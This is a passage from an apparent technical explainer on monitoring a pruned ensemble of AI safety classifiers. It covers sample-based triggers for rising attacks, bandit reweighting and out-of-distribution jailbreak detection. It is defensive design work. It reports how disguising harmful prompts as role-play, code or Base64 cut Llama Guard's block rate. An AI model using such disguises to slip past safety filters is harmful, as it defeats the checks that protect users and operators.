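| Sample | Confirmed cases needed | False trigger | Average time to detect the rise | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
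| 1% | 2 | 0.7% | 12.5 days | 200 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.8% | 3.1 days | 50 |

The larger sample cuts the extra misses by three-quarters with about the same risk of a false trigger. These figures are based on the assumptions that reviewers are always right and that attacks arrive independently. One person sending the same prompt 50 times could set off either trigger, so reviewers should count near-identical prompts from one account as a single case.

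Sampling can't reveal attacks that every member, kept or removed, misses. Labelling random prompts by hand would find very few of these attacks. User reports and deliberate attempts to break the system are better ways to find them. The operator should also repeat the test when the safety policy changes or a provider updates one of the kept members, even if the sample shows nothing unusual.

In 2022, *Bandits for Online Calibration* described how Meta combined many risk models into one score that ranked social media content for human review. The models' relative reliability changed with the kinds of violation, so Meta used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from feedback which choices work best in which circumstances, to keep adjusting how their outputs counted. This improved its main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%. Such reweighting can respond to changes without a full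 new test, which Aegis's repeated cycle has to wait for. Unlike that cycle, though, it saves no computation between tests, because a model has to keep running for its score to count.

A newer approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed the need for this by disguising 100 harmful prompts in three ways. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the original prompts, but only 50% when they were placed in a role-play template, 20% when they were placed in computer code, and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

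One classifier measures how far its internal representation of each prompt lies from those of its safe and unsafe training examples. If a prompt lies far from both, a small part of the classifier is updated. This distance check detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, and the classifier needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack.

That precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, it implies a false positive rate of about 3.2%. Among a million prompts with 100 attacks, the detector would flag about 32,000 harmless prompts and 95 or 96 attacks. People couldn't review that many every day, but the removed members could process them at about 3% of the cost of running on all traffic. A random sample of the same size would contain only about three attacks. This comparison probably favours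 the detector too much, because Yang and colleagues included other jailbreaks in its training as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The operator also needs a random sample, because an attack written in ordinary language may not look unfamiliar.

When a trigger fires, the combination rule determines whether to restore the member before or after the new test. Under the any-flag rule, the operator can restore it immediately, but false alarms may exceed the limit if the operator lowered the other thresholds after pruning. The operator can avoid choosing new thresholds during an attack by working them out for both versions of the ensemble during the original test. Under a majority vote, an extra member can increase misses, so the operator should test the larger ensemble first or let the returning specialist flag items on its own until the test is done.
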